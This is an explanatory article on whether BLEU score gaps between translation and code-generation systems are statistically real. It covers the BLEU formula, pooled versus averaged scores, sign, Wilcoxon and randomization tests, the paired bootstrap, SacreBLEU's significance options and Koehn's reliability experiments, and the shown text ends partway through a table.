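# Is a metric gain real? Significance tests and BLEU score differences in text and code generation

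## What does a gap between two metric scores leave undecided?

To compare systems that translate, write or program, researchers usually run each one on a test set, a fixed collection of inputs kept out of training. A scoring program then turns each system's outputs into one number, the metric score. The best-known metric, BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short word sequences the outputs share with references, which are texts that humans wrote for the same inputs. Significance tests are statistical methods for judging whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance in which inputs the test set contains.

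Suppose an older model, A, scores 30 BLEU on a test set of 500 sentences, and a new model, B, scores 32 on the same 500. Anyone who reruns the scoring program on the same outputs will get the same two-point gain, but readers usually care about more than those 500 sentences. When they ask whether the gain is real, they could mean any of three questions. Would B still lead on other inputs of the same kind? Would it still lead if the team retrained both models or sampled new outputs from them? Is B's output better for the people who use it?

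Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the metric in *BLEU* (2002) and also considered whether a score gap would hold on other inputs. Two of the commercial translation systems they tested scored about one point apart (8.3 and 9.3) on 500 sentences. To find out whether another random 500 would put the two in the same order, they split the test set into 20 blocks, and the lead was consistent enough across the blocks for them to conclude that it would.

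It does not always hold up. Two years later, Koehn's *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* used a test set of 30,000 sentences, far more than usual, to see how much a score gap depends on which sentences are tested. It compared a Spanish-English system with a Danish-English one on sentences that shared the same English reference. The Spanish system led by 2.0 points over all 30,000 sentences, the same gap as between B and A. When Koehn divided the sentences into 100 test sets of 300 each, the Spanish system led by about four points on some sets, and the Danish system led by 0.07 on one. A team with only one of these small sets could have reported a large gain or almost no difference, depending on which set it had.

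Two models' scores can differ by chance even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, because a different draw of questions would change the totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions, on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. For a model that can answer half of all such questions, the number right has a standard deviation of 5 across draws of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is very little evidence that the second model is better.

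Sometimes the goal is to do well on the fixed test set itself. Wang's example is a driving-theory test with public questions, where anyone who can answer those questions passes. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement about AI benchmarks by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider supply of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most claims of progress are, explicitly or implicitly, about generalized accuracy.

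Adding test sentences cannot show whether a gap would persist if the models were rerun. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Wang calls this prediction noise, as opposed to the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. Training is also partly random. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, repeated the tuning of two Chinese-English systems 300 times each. One system was better by 1.5 BLEU points on average, but the two spreads of scores overlapped, so a researcher who tuned each system once could have concluded that the other was better.

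BLEU compares strings and does not measure what users think of the output. Clark and colleagues, who wanted to make metric comparisons more trustworthy, warned that even a statistically reliable score cannot replace thorough human analysis. The case for using BLEU is weaker in code generation, because researchers borrowed the metric from translation. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) points out that recent papers had claimed that one model was better than another based on minimal score differences, when it was unclear how large a difference would justify such a claim.

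B could have the higher BLEU score on every new test set and after every retraining, and still produce translations that readers like less. This is possible because of what BLEU counts.

### The BLEU formula, with an example

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU uses a precision, *p*ₙ, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. A rule called clipping limits each n-gram's matches to the number of times it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues illustrate the need for this rule with an output that repeats "the" seven times. If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping lowers the single-word precision from 7/7 to 2/7.

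$$
p_n=\frac{\text{clipped n-gram matches, summed over the test set}}{\text{n-grams in the output, summed over the test set}}
$$

$$
\text{BLEU}=100\cdot BP\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4},\qquad
BP=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}
$$

Here *c* is the total length of the output in words and *r* is the total length of the references. Where a sentence has several references, the one closest in length counts towards *r*, and clipping uses the highest count in any single reference. The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Papineni and colleagues preferred it to an ordinary average, which single-word matches would dominate because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows. *BP* is the brevity penalty, without which a system could score very well by writing almost nothing. For example, the two-word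 output "of the" can score 2/2 on single words and 1/1 on pairs against a reference of sixteen or more words.

For the reference "the committee will meet again on tuesday in geneva", one system gets everything right except the day, which it gives as "monday". Another writes "the panel reconvenes in geneva on tuesday", which is a good paraphrase.

| | Wrong day | Correct paraphrase | Both, counts pooled |
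|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8/9 | 5/7 | 13/16 |
| Two-word sequences | 6/8 | 2/6 | 8/14 |
| Three-word sequences | 4/7 | 0/5 | 4/12 |
| Four-word sequences | 3/6 | 0/4 | 3/10 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 66 | 0 | 41 |

The wrong word in the first output removes one of the nine single-word matches and three of the six four-word matches. The output still scores 66, which would be very high for a whole test set. The paraphrase would be more useful to anyone booking a flight, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. It scores 0 because a single zero among the precisions makes the whole product zero.

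A BLEU score is also hard to interpret on its own. Koehn remarks that the meaning of a score like 28.9 depends on things like the number of references. Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translator at 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two. The 30 and the 32 in the opening case can be compared only because A and B were scored against the same references.

Many different changes could raise a BLEU score by two points. Suppose system A scores 30 and system B scores 32, a relative rise of about 6.7 percent. All four n-gram precisions could be higher by that much. Or the precision on four-word sequences could be 29 percent higher with the other three unchanged, since BLEU takes the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. Or the precisions could all be the same, with A's output 6 percent shorter than the references and B's exactly as long, in which case the brevity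 penalty accounts for the whole gap. A reader who sees only "+2 BLEU" can't tell which of these happened.

### Why BLEU is not an average of sentence scores

The zero for the paraphrase shows a defect in BLEU when it is used on single sentences. Koehn says that BLEU does not work on single sentences because the four-word precision is so often 0. Papineni and colleagues intended it for whole test sets. They add up the matches over all the sentences before dividing, which gives a corpus-level score. In a test set of reasonable size, some four-word sequence will nearly always match, so the score is rarely 0.

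BLEU's designers had other reasons for pooling. A brevity penalty calculated for each sentence would heavily punish small deviations in short sentences, where one missing word is a large share of the length. They also expected BLEU to disagree with human judges on many individual sentences. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" scores badly if all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia". The designers expected such accidents to affect all systems alike and cancel out over a test set.

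Researchers who need a score for one sentence use smoothing, which replaces each zero match count with a small positive value. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020), for instance, uses exponential smoothing, which in its usual form credits half a match at the first sequence length that has none, a quarter at the next, and so on. The Geneva paraphrase then scores about 15 instead of 0, which is more sensible but depends a good deal on the smoothing rule.

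The last column of the table treats the two outputs as a tiny test set. Pooling their counts gives a BLEU of 41, while averaging their separate scores of 66 and 0 gives 33. The same thing happens with real output. *The TCG CREST -- RKMVERI Submission* (2025), an entry in an Indian AI competition, reports two scores for the same translations of audio recordings, 20.9 with all the text joined together and 16.6 when the team scores each file separately and averages the results. The difference is over four points, twice the gap between A and B.

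Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, explain the difference between averaged and pooled scores using a simplified BLEU with only one precision and no brevity penalty. Averaging sentence scores weights every sentence equally, while pooling weights each sentence in proportion to its length, so a 40-word sentence counts four times as much as a 10-word one.

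Averaging sentence scores can rank two systems differently from pooling counts across the test set. Suppose a test set has one sentence of 10 words and one of 40, and the metric counts only single-word matches. System X matches 5 of the 10 and 24 of the 40. System Y matches 8 of the 10 and 20 of the 40. Averaging the two ratios puts Y ahead, 65 percent to 55. Pooling puts X ahead, with 29 words out of 50 to Y's 28. Both rankings are valid, because the average describes the typical sentence and the pooled score describes the typical word. In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn that a model that learns to raise its average sentence score can get worse on the pooled score that researchers later report.

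Cavalin and colleagues looked through 345 papers and found only one that averaged sentence-level BLEU, so "32 BLEU" in a paper almost certainly means the pooled score.

Significance testing is harder for BLEU than for accuracy. Accuracy is a plain average of 0s and 1s, one for each question, so a textbook formula gives its uncertainty. Koehn notes that the formula does not carry over to BLEU, because BLEU is not the mean of single-sentence scores. The usual solution is to rearrange or redraw the test sentences many times by computer and recalculate the pooled BLEU score each time.

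### What a significance test says about the two points

However the computer does it, the result comes in a standard vocabulary. A test starts from a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the researcher hopes to rule out. For the opening case it is that A and B do not really differ on sentences of this kind, and that the two points come from the luck of the draw. (A one-sided version, which Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, use, has the new system no better than the old.)

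The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. Suppose a test on A and B gives p = 0.03. Then two models that did not really differ would score two or more points apart, in either direction, on about 3 in every 100 test sets of this size.

The p-value of 0.03 is calculated by assuming that A and B are equally good, so it cannot be the probability that they are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts that misreading first in its list of 25 common mistakes. The calculation also assumes, among other things, that nobody picked this result for publication because its p-value was small. A team that tries 20 useless changes to its model, each with an independent test, has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05.

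The conventional threshold is 0.05, and researchers are supposed to fix the threshold before they look at the data. They call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below the threshold. If A and B do not differ, a team that announces B is better has made a Type I error. If B is better but the p-value is not below the threshold, the team has made a Type II error. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 limits the risk of a Type I error to 5 percent, but it guarantees no such limit for Type II errors.

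A confidence interval is usually more informative than a p-value because it is in BLEU points. With a two-point gap and p = 0.03, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.2 to 3.8. Roughly, the true gaps that fit the data reasonably well range from almost nothing to nearly twice what the paper reports. As Greenland and colleagues stress, the "95 percent" describes the method over many uses, not this one interval. For example, Koehn computed a 95 percent interval for the Spanish-English system's score from each of his 100 small test sets, and 97 of them contained 28.9, the system's score on all 30,000 sentences. The interval from the first test set ran from 26.5 to 30.7.

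Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) give the example of a dialogue system that 65 percent of all people prefer to another. With 100 people surveyed, the preference would be statistically significant more than 80 percent of the time, but with 25 it would be significant about 30 percent of the time. For translation, they estimate that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75 percent power to detect a difference of one BLEU point, a little under the 80 percent that researchers often treat as the minimum.

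In the invented example of A and B, the interval from 0.2 to 3.8 means that a gap must reach about 1.8 points on these 500 sentences to be significant. If B is truly two points better, and measured gaps follow a bell curve around the true gap, a new test set of the same size would give a significant result only about 58 percent of the time. If B is truly one point better, the figure drops to about 19 percent, and almost all of those significant results would show a gain of at least 1.8 points, nearly double the true one. Card and colleagues warn that small experiments miss most real improvements and exaggerate the ones they detect. When journals and conferences prefer significant results, readers see the exaggerated ones.

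A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two systems are equally good. With 500 sentences, the test set may just have been too small to detect a difference.

A p-value below 0.05 also does not show that the difference is large or useful. Wasserstein and Lazar write in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. The typical error in a measured gap shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences. With 50,000 sentences instead of 500, the error would be a tenth of the size, and a gap of 0.2 BLEU points would give the same p = 0.03 as a gap of two points with 500 sentences.

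Papineni and colleagues also asked ten native English speakers to rate the translations from 1 to 5. The two commercial systems that were one BLEU point apart differed significantly in these ratings, in the same direction as their BLEU scores, but the average difference was 0.114 on the five-point scale.

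## How do paired tests separate a real gap from test-set chance?

If models A and B translate the same 500 sentences and the set happens to contain many hard ones, both scores drop, but much of the drop cancels out in the difference between them. A paired test uses this by comparing the two models on the same items, while an unpaired test treats the scores as though each model had its own test set.

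For a metric that averages item scores, such as accuracy, a formula shows how much pairing helps. The variance of the gap between the two averages is

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap})=\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_A s_B}{n}
$$

Here *n* is the number of items, the two *s* terms are the standard deviations of A's and B's item scores, and *ρ* is the correlation between the models' scores on the same items. It is close to 1 if the models succeed and fail on the same items, and 0 if one model's result on an item doesn't help predict the other's. The first two terms are the noise in each model's average, and the third subtracts the noise they share. An unpaired test leaves out the third term. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one.

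Suppose the 500 items are right-or-wrong questions on which A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.64. The item scores then have standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.48. If the two models' scores are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.031, so the gap of 0.04 is only 1.3 standard errors and the p-value is 0.19. If their scores on the same items have a correlation of 0.6, a paired test lowers the standard error to 0.019, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors and the p-value is 0.04. An unpaired test would need about 1,250 questions for each model to reach the same precision.

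With that correlation, both models are right on about 263 of the 500 questions and both are wrong on about 143. The evidence for which model is better comes only from the other 94 questions, where B alone is right on 57 and A alone is right on 37.

Translation systems' scores also tend to rise and fall together across test sets. On Koehn's 100 small test sets, the Spanish-English system scored between 27 and 31 BLEU, and its lead over the Danish-English system also varied by about four points. If the two scores were independent, the lead's variance would be about twice that of a single score. The lead instead varied about as much as a single score, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.5.

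### Three tests on eight item differences

The p-values of 0.19 and 0.04 were calculated by assuming that measured gaps follow a bell curve. Non-parametric tests don't need this assumption, and the simplest ones get a p-value by counting, which is easy to follow on a very small test set. Suppose a new model's scores on eight items differ from the old model's by +8, +6, −2, +5, +3, −1, +7 and +4, an average lead of 3.75.

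The sign test looks only at which model did better on each item.

1. Count the wins and losses, leaving out any ties. The new model has six wins and two losses.
2. If neither model is better, each item is like the toss of a fair coin. Eight tosses can come out in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns.
3. Count the patterns at least as lopsided as six to two. There is one pattern with no losses, 8 with one loss and 28 with two, which makes 37. Another 37 patterns favour the old model by as much.
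4. Divide by the total. The two-sided p-value is 74/256, or 0.29.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes account of which differences are large and which are small.

1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. In this example the sizes run from 1 to 8, so each difference has a rank equal to its size.
2. Add up the ranks of the losses, which gives 1 + 2 = 3.
3. If neither model is better, each rank is equally likely to belong to a win or a loss, which again makes 256 patterns. In five of them the losses add up to 3 or less: no losses at all, a single loss at rank 1, 2 or 3, or losses at ranks 1 and 2. In another five, the same is true of the wins.
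4. The two-sided p-value is 10/256, or 0.039.

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the new model's lead is significant by the Wilcoxon test but not by the sign test. The new model's two losses are also the two smallest differences, which the sign test doesn't take into account. It counts all 28 patterns with two losses as equally strong evidence, whereas the Wilcoxon test counts only the strongest of the 28, the one that occurred. With eight items, even seven wins and one loss aren't significant by the sign test (p = 0.07). This is why Dror and colleagues rate the sign test as less powerful. But it assumes less. Its null hypothesis is only that each model is equally likely to win an item, while the Wilcoxon test's is that the differences are spread symmetrically around zero.

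A third test, called the Fisher-Pitman test or exact randomization of the mean, uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. Swapping the two models' scores on an item flips the sign of that item's difference, and if the models are interchangeable, either sign is equally likely. The test goes through all 256 combinations of signs and counts how often the average is at least 3.75 in either direction. The sizes of the eight differences add up to 36, and the observed sum is 30 because the losses add up to 3. Any pattern with a sum of 30 or more must also have losses of 3 or less. Because the sizes here equal their ranks, the test counts the same patterns as Wilcoxon's and gives the same p-value, 0.039.

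They can disagree a great deal on other data. Suppose the new model had failed badly on the third item, with a difference of −20 instead of −2.

| | Original differences | −20 in place of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Sign test | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.039 | 0.25 |
| Exact randomization of the mean | 0.039 | 0.74 |

The sign test gives the same result as before because it ignores the size of a loss. The Wilcoxon test gives the failure the highest rank, 8, but it would have given the same rank to a difference of −9. Only randomization of the mean uses the full size of the failure. A team could reasonably use the sign test to support a claim that its model wins on most items, but it should test the average if it claims a higher average score.

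### Why BLEU needs a different kind of test

The sign test and the Wilcoxon test both use the difference between two systems' scores on each test item. Corpus-level BLEU doesn't provide these differences because it is not an average of sentence scores.

A researcher could give each sentence its own smoothed BLEU score and run a Wilcoxon test on those scores. The p-value would then apply to the sentence scores, which can favour the system with the lower pooled score, as with systems X and Y earlier. The researcher could instead divide the test set into blocks, as Papineni and colleagues did, compute BLEU for each block, and run a sign or Wilcoxon test on the differences between the systems' block scores. However, 500 sentences in 20 blocks provide only 20 differences.

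*Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (Dror and Reichart, 2018) lists only two kinds of valid test for BLEU, the bootstrap and permutation tests, and advises using the paired version whenever two systems share a test set. Dror and colleagues found that only 63 of the 180 experimental long papers from a leading 2017 computational linguistics conference reported a significance test. Of the 42 papers that named the test, six used an unsuitable one. One mistake they list is using a t-test, which assumes a normal distribution, for a metric that isn't an average.

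The bootstrap and permutation tests suit BLEU because they require only a program that can score an altered test set.

### The paired bootstrap

A researcher who wants to know how much a gap varies would ideally collect a thousand test sets and measure the gap on each. The bootstrap makes do with one by repeatedly drawing sentences from it with replacement, so that some sentences occur two or three times in a redraw and others not at all. In a typical redraw, about 37 percent of the original sentences are missing. The paired version has these steps:

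1. Run both systems once on the *n* test sentences, and compute the observed gap in BLEU.
2. Draw *n* sentences at random from the test set, with replacement.
3. Compute the corpus-level BLEU of each system on this redrawn set, using the same sentences for both, and subtract one score from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 1,000.
5. Sort the 1,000 gaps and drop the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The remaining gaps span a 95 percent confidence interval for the true gap.
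6. If the interval does not contain zero, call the difference significant at the 0.05 level.

The pairing happens in step 3. If each system had its own random draw, one would often get easier sentences, and the gaps would vary as widely as they do in an unpaired test.

Zhang, Vogel and Waibel, in *Interpreting BLEU/NIST Scores*, used this interval to compare seven Chinese-English systems. Researchers have since applied the paired bootstrap well beyond translation, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov used it on models that generate code. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don’t Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, argues that researchers should report the interval itself and not just whether it contains zero. In one of Bestgen's examples, two systems classify opinions in laptop reviews, and the better one leads by almost 0.05 in accuracy, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.08. The lead is significant,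 but the true lead could be almost negligible or large enough to matter in an application.

Bestgen computes the interval with a corrected method, BCa, which works better on skewed distributions than cutting off the tails. For BLEU gaps on a test set of ordinary size, the distribution is usually close to a bell curve, so the choice of method makes little difference.

The bootstrap assumes that the test set represents all the sentences the researcher cares about. Resampling can't add anything the test set lacks, so if the test set consists of news articles, the interval shows how the gap would vary on other news articles, not on medical leaflets. The assumption is also riskier with a small test set, because a few odd sentences can make up a large part of it.

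### Storing the counts

Zhang and colleagues point out that each system needs to translate the sentences only once, even though the procedure uses a thousand test sets, because most systems translate a sentence the same way whichever test set it appears in. Their program also counts the n-gram matches only once for each sentence, stores the counts, and redraws those.

BLEU needs ten numbers per sentence and system: the clipped matches for the four n-gram lengths, the total n-grams for the same four lengths, the length of the output, and the length of the reference. The two Geneva outputs from the BLEU example look like this in storage:

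| | Matches (n = 1 to 4) | Totals (n = 1 to 4) | Output length | Reference length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong day | 8, 6, 4, 3 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Correct paraphrase | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 7 | 9 |

If a redraw contains the first output twice and the second once, the program adds the first row twice and the second row once. The sums are 21, 14, 8 and 6 matches out of totals of 25, 22, 19 and 16, with 25 words of output against 27 words of reference. The BLEU formula turns these sums into a score of about 50 without using the text again. For 500 sentences, two systems and 1,000 redraws, the test takes about ten million additions, which a laptop can do in seconds.

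Dror and colleagues recommend the simpler sign or Wilcoxon test for very large datasets because resampling takes so much computing, but that is rarely a problem for BLEU when the n-gram counts are already stored.

The shortcut fails when a system uses earlier sentences in a document to translate later ones. The natural solution is to redraw whole documents. This is also safer when a test set contains many sentences from the same article, because sentences by one author on one topic are not independent evidence.

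### Approximate randomization

Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, recommended a different method, approximate randomization, for comparing translation systems. It extends the sign-flipping test on the eight items to metrics that aren't averages. For BLEU, it swaps the two systems' outputs instead of flipping the signs of differences.

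1. Compute the observed gap in BLEU, ignoring its sign.
2. For each sentence, toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, swap the two systems' outputs for that sentence, so that A's translation counts as B's and B's as A's.
3. Compute the corpus-level BLEU of the two shuffled sets of outputs and the gap between them, again ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *R* times, typically 10,000, and let *c* be the number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one.
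5. The p-value is (*c* + 1)/(*R* + 1).

In every shuffle, each sentence appears once on each side, and only the labels change. The stored counts work here too, since swapping two translations just swaps their rows of counts.

The test is "approximate" because it uses a random sample of the possible shuffles. Eight items have only 256 possible shuffles, but 500 sentences have 2⁵⁰⁰, a number with 151 digits. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the shuffles. This keeps the p-value above zero, since a p-value of zero would be too strong a conclusion from 10,000 random shuffles.

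The bootstrap estimates how the gap would vary across test sets if the two systems differed as much as they seem to. In the opening case, where B is two points ahead, the 1,000 bootstrap gaps would cluster around 2, and the researcher would check whether zero lies far out in the tail. Randomization instead estimates what gaps would arise if the labels "A" and "B" were interchangeable. Those gaps would cluster around zero, so the researcher would check whether the observed gap of 2 is far out in the tail.

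The bootstrap can produce a confidence interval for the gap, but basic approximate randomization can't, because all its simulations assume that the two systems don't differ. However, as Riezler and Maxwell explain, randomization doesn't require the test set to be representative, as the bootstrap does. It tests whether it matters which system produced which output on these particular sentences. To draw conclusions about other sentences, researchers have to judge for themselves how typical the test set is. Riezler and Maxwell also thought that the bootstrap was less accurate than randomization, which later researchers disputed.

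### Turning redraws into a p-value

Koehn, who made the paired bootstrap popular in translation research, concluded that a system is better "with 95% statistical significance" if it has the higher BLEU score in at least 95 percent of the redraws. Counting wins this way differs from the usual method of computing a p-value.

A reading group at UFAL, Charles University's computational linguistics institute, objected that the share of redraws in which one system beat the other isn't a confidence level. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, likewise note that Koehn's method doesn't try to simulate the null hypothesis, which a p-value requires by definition.

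The share of redraws in which B loses is often very close to a p-value, because the redrawn gaps tend to spread symmetrically around their centre. In the opening case, they form a bell curve around 2 with a standard error of about 0.92, and B loses in the 1.5 percent that fall below zero. If the researcher shifts the whole curve down so that it centres on zero, as it would under the null hypothesis, the share above 2 is also 1.5 percent. The two shares can differ if the curve is lopsided.

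That 1.5 percent is a one-sided p-value because it doesn't count equally large leads for A. Doubling it gives the two-sided p-value of 0.03 from the opening case. Likewise, winning 95 percent of redraws gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05 and a two-sided p-value of 0.10. To pass a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, a system has to win 97.5 percent of redraws. If B won 960 of 1,000 redraws, it would count as better under Koehn's rule, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would still contain zero.

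One-sided tests are legitimate if the researcher decided beforehand to look only for an improvement. However, a reader who sees "p < 0.05" can't tell whether the test was one-sided or two-sided unless the paper specifies it, and the same data can meet that threshold in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one.

Shifting the redrawn gaps so that they average zero is a standard way to get a p-value from the bootstrap. In Graham and colleagues' two-sided version, the program subtracts the average redrawn gap from each redrawn gap, drops the sign, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed gap. For a typical pair of systems with close BLEU scores, they found 14 simulated gaps beyond the cut-off with a one-sided version of this test, 13 with Koehn's counting of losses, and 11 with one-sided randomization.

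### The two tests in SacreBLEU

*Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on translation research, complained that researchers had to run these tests with slow, isolated scripts or outdated software. According to an update to the post, both tests were added in version 2.0 of SacreBLEU, a free program that many translation researchers use to compute BLEU in a standard way.

The option `--paired-bs` runs the paired bootstrap, with 1,000 redraws by default, and `--paired-ar` runs approximate randomization, with 10,000 shuffles by default. The program treats the first system on the command line as the baseline and compares each of the others only with it. Its random number generator starts from the seed 12345 unless the user changes it, so anyone who repeats the test gets the same p-value.

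A fixed seed makes the p-value repeatable but not more accurate. If the exact value is 0.05, a test with 1,000 redraws will usually give a value between 0.036 and 0.064, depending on the seed. With 10,000 redraws, the range is 0.046 to 0.054. More redraws are worth the extra seconds when a result is near the threshold.

The SacreBLEU documentation includes an example with English-German systems from a 2017 translation competition. The baseline scores 26.6 BLEU and a system called online-B scores 26.7. The bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.3077 for this gap, and approximate randomization gives 0.8066. Neither is significant, but the p-values differ widely even though both tests use the same sentences.

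Most of it comes from how the bootstrap p-value is calculated. According to the documentation, the results match those of *bootstrap-hypothesis-difference-significance.pl*, a script from the older translation toolkit Moses. The script takes the absolute value of each redrawn gap before subtracting the average, whereas Graham and colleagues recommend subtracting the average first. They had found the script's order in Riezler and Maxwell's published bootstrap procedure and warned that it amounts to a one-sided test.

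A rough calculation supports this explanation. A two-sided p-value of 0.81 means the observed gap is about a quarter of a standard error. If the redrawn gaps follow a normal distribution, the formula in the Moses script gives about 0.30, close to the 0.3077 in the example. For two systems with the same score, the formula would give about 0.42, whereas a two-sided test gives 1.

This matters more for gaps near the threshold, where the formula gives about half the two-sided p-value, so a SacreBLEU bootstrap p-value of 0.04 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. Users have little reason to suspect this because the note SacreBLEU prints under its results describes a two-sided test. Anyone who wants a two-sided result can double a small bootstrap p-value or use `--paired-ar`.

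The same example shows that comparing two systems' separate confidence intervals can be misleading. SacreBLEU also reports chrF2, a metric that compares sequences of characters where BLEU compares words. The baseline scores 55.9 ± 0.5 chrF2 and online-B scores 56.3 ± 0.5. The intervals mostly overlap, and an unpaired test based on them would give a p-value of about 0.27. Approximate randomization, which is paired, gives 0.0385. Many of the same sentences are hard for both systems, so the gap between their scores varies much less than either score does.

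The program prints an interval for each system's score but not for the gap between the scores. Researchers who want to report an interval for the gap, as Bestgen recommends, have to compute it themselves from the redraws.

### A paired bootstrap on 371 sentences

Dhar, Thokchom and Singh (2026) did compute it in *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair*, the first study of machine translation between English and Pnar. Pnar has about 400,000 speakers in north-east India. They trained their systems on 9,563 sentence pairs from a newspaper and tested them on 371 others.

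In each direction, they tried two additions to a translation system. One was a reordering model, which helps the system rearrange words, since Pnar puts the verb at the end of the sentence. The other was a tuning procedure that adjusts the system's internal weights to maximize its BLEU score on 300 further sentences. They ran the paired bootstrap with 1,000 redraws and scored each one with SacreBLEU.

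| Direction | Addition | Change in BLEU | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pnar to English | Reordering | +3.72 | 3.16 to 4.30 | < 0.001 |
| Pnar to English | Tuning | −2.50 | −3.24 to −1.75 | < 0.001 |
| English to Pnar | Reordering | −1.02 | −2.19 to 0.11 | 0.084 |
| English to Pnar | Tuning | −3.22 | −3.96 to −2.43 | < 0.001 |

Three of the four changes are far too large to be explained by which 371 sentences happened to be in the test set. For reordering into English, even the lower end of the interval is a gain of more than three points. Tuning for BLEU lowered BLEU in both directions, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to the small number of tuning sentences.

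Whether the remaining result is significant depends on the rule used. Reordering lowered the score by 1.02 points for translation into Pnar, and the interval just includes zero. The p-value of 0.084 is two-sided, so the system without reordering must have won about 958 of the 1,000 redraws, which would have made it the better system under Koehn's rule. Dhar and colleagues used the two-sided interval and call the difference not significant.

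That interval is 2.3 points wide, while the one for tuning in the same direction is 1.5 points wide, although both use the same 371 sentences. The first is probably wider because pairing helped less. Dhar and colleagues noticed that the system without reordering mostly copied English words into its output, while the system with reordering produced real Pnar. Systems that differ this much tend to do well on different sentences, so their scores are less correlated and the gap between them is less stable.

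They also take the lack of significance as support for their view that the first system scored higher because it copied names. The test can't settle that. English names in a Pnar newspaper match the reference whether a system translates the text or copies it, so a copying system could keep its one-point lead on any number of new articles. On a larger test set, that lead might well become significant even though the output would still be mostly English.

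## How reliable are these tests, and how large a gap can they detect?

A researcher can check a significance test by running it on pairs of systems where the better one is already known. Koehn did this for the paired bootstrap, using the same 30,000 sentences as before, which come from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in 11 languages. Koehn used one translation method to train systems from several source languages into English, then compared nine pairs of them. The system with the higher BLEU score on all 30,000 sentences counted as the better one.

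Koehn then divided the sentences into 300 test sets of 100 sentences, 100 sets of 300, 50 sets of 600 and 10 sets of 3,000, and ran the paired bootstrap on each set. The table gives the share of test sets on which the better system won at least 95 percent of the redraws. If the worse system reached that threshold on any test sets, its share is in brackets.

| Better and worse system | True gap | 100 sentences | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
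|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Danish | 0.5 | 7% (2%) | 12% (1%) | 10% | 30% |
| Spanish, Portuguese | 1.5 | 33% (1%) | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| Danish, Greek | 1.6 | 24% | 48% | 74% | 100% |
| Spanish, Danish | 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Portuguese, Greek | 2.1 | 38% | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| German, Finnish | 2.4 | 53% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Greek, German | 2.7 | 65% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
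| Danish, German | 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greek, Finnish | 5.1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a true gap of 2.0 points, 300 sentences gave a significant result 65 percent of the time, and 3,000 sentences always did. With a true gap of half a point, 300 sentences gave a correct significant result 12 percent of the time and a wrong one 1 percent of the time. Even with 3,000 sentences, only three of the ten test sets gave a significant result.

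Koehn concluded that 300 sentences are enough to reliably identify the better system if the true gap is at least two to three points. "Reliably" is an overstatement for a two-point gap, since about a third of the test sets gave no significant result. With a two-sided test, which requires one system to score higher in 97.5 percent of redraws, nearly half would have given no significant result. Koehn also limited the finding to this set-up, because the result depends heavily on how similar the two systems are.

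Koehn also sorted all 4,140 comparisons by how many of the redraws the leading system won, and checked how often that system really was better.

| Redraws won by the leader | Comparisons | Leader was really better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,042 | 100% |
| 99 to 99.9% | 738 | 100% |
| 98 to 98.9% | 245 | 99% |
| 95 to 97.9% | 394 | 98% |
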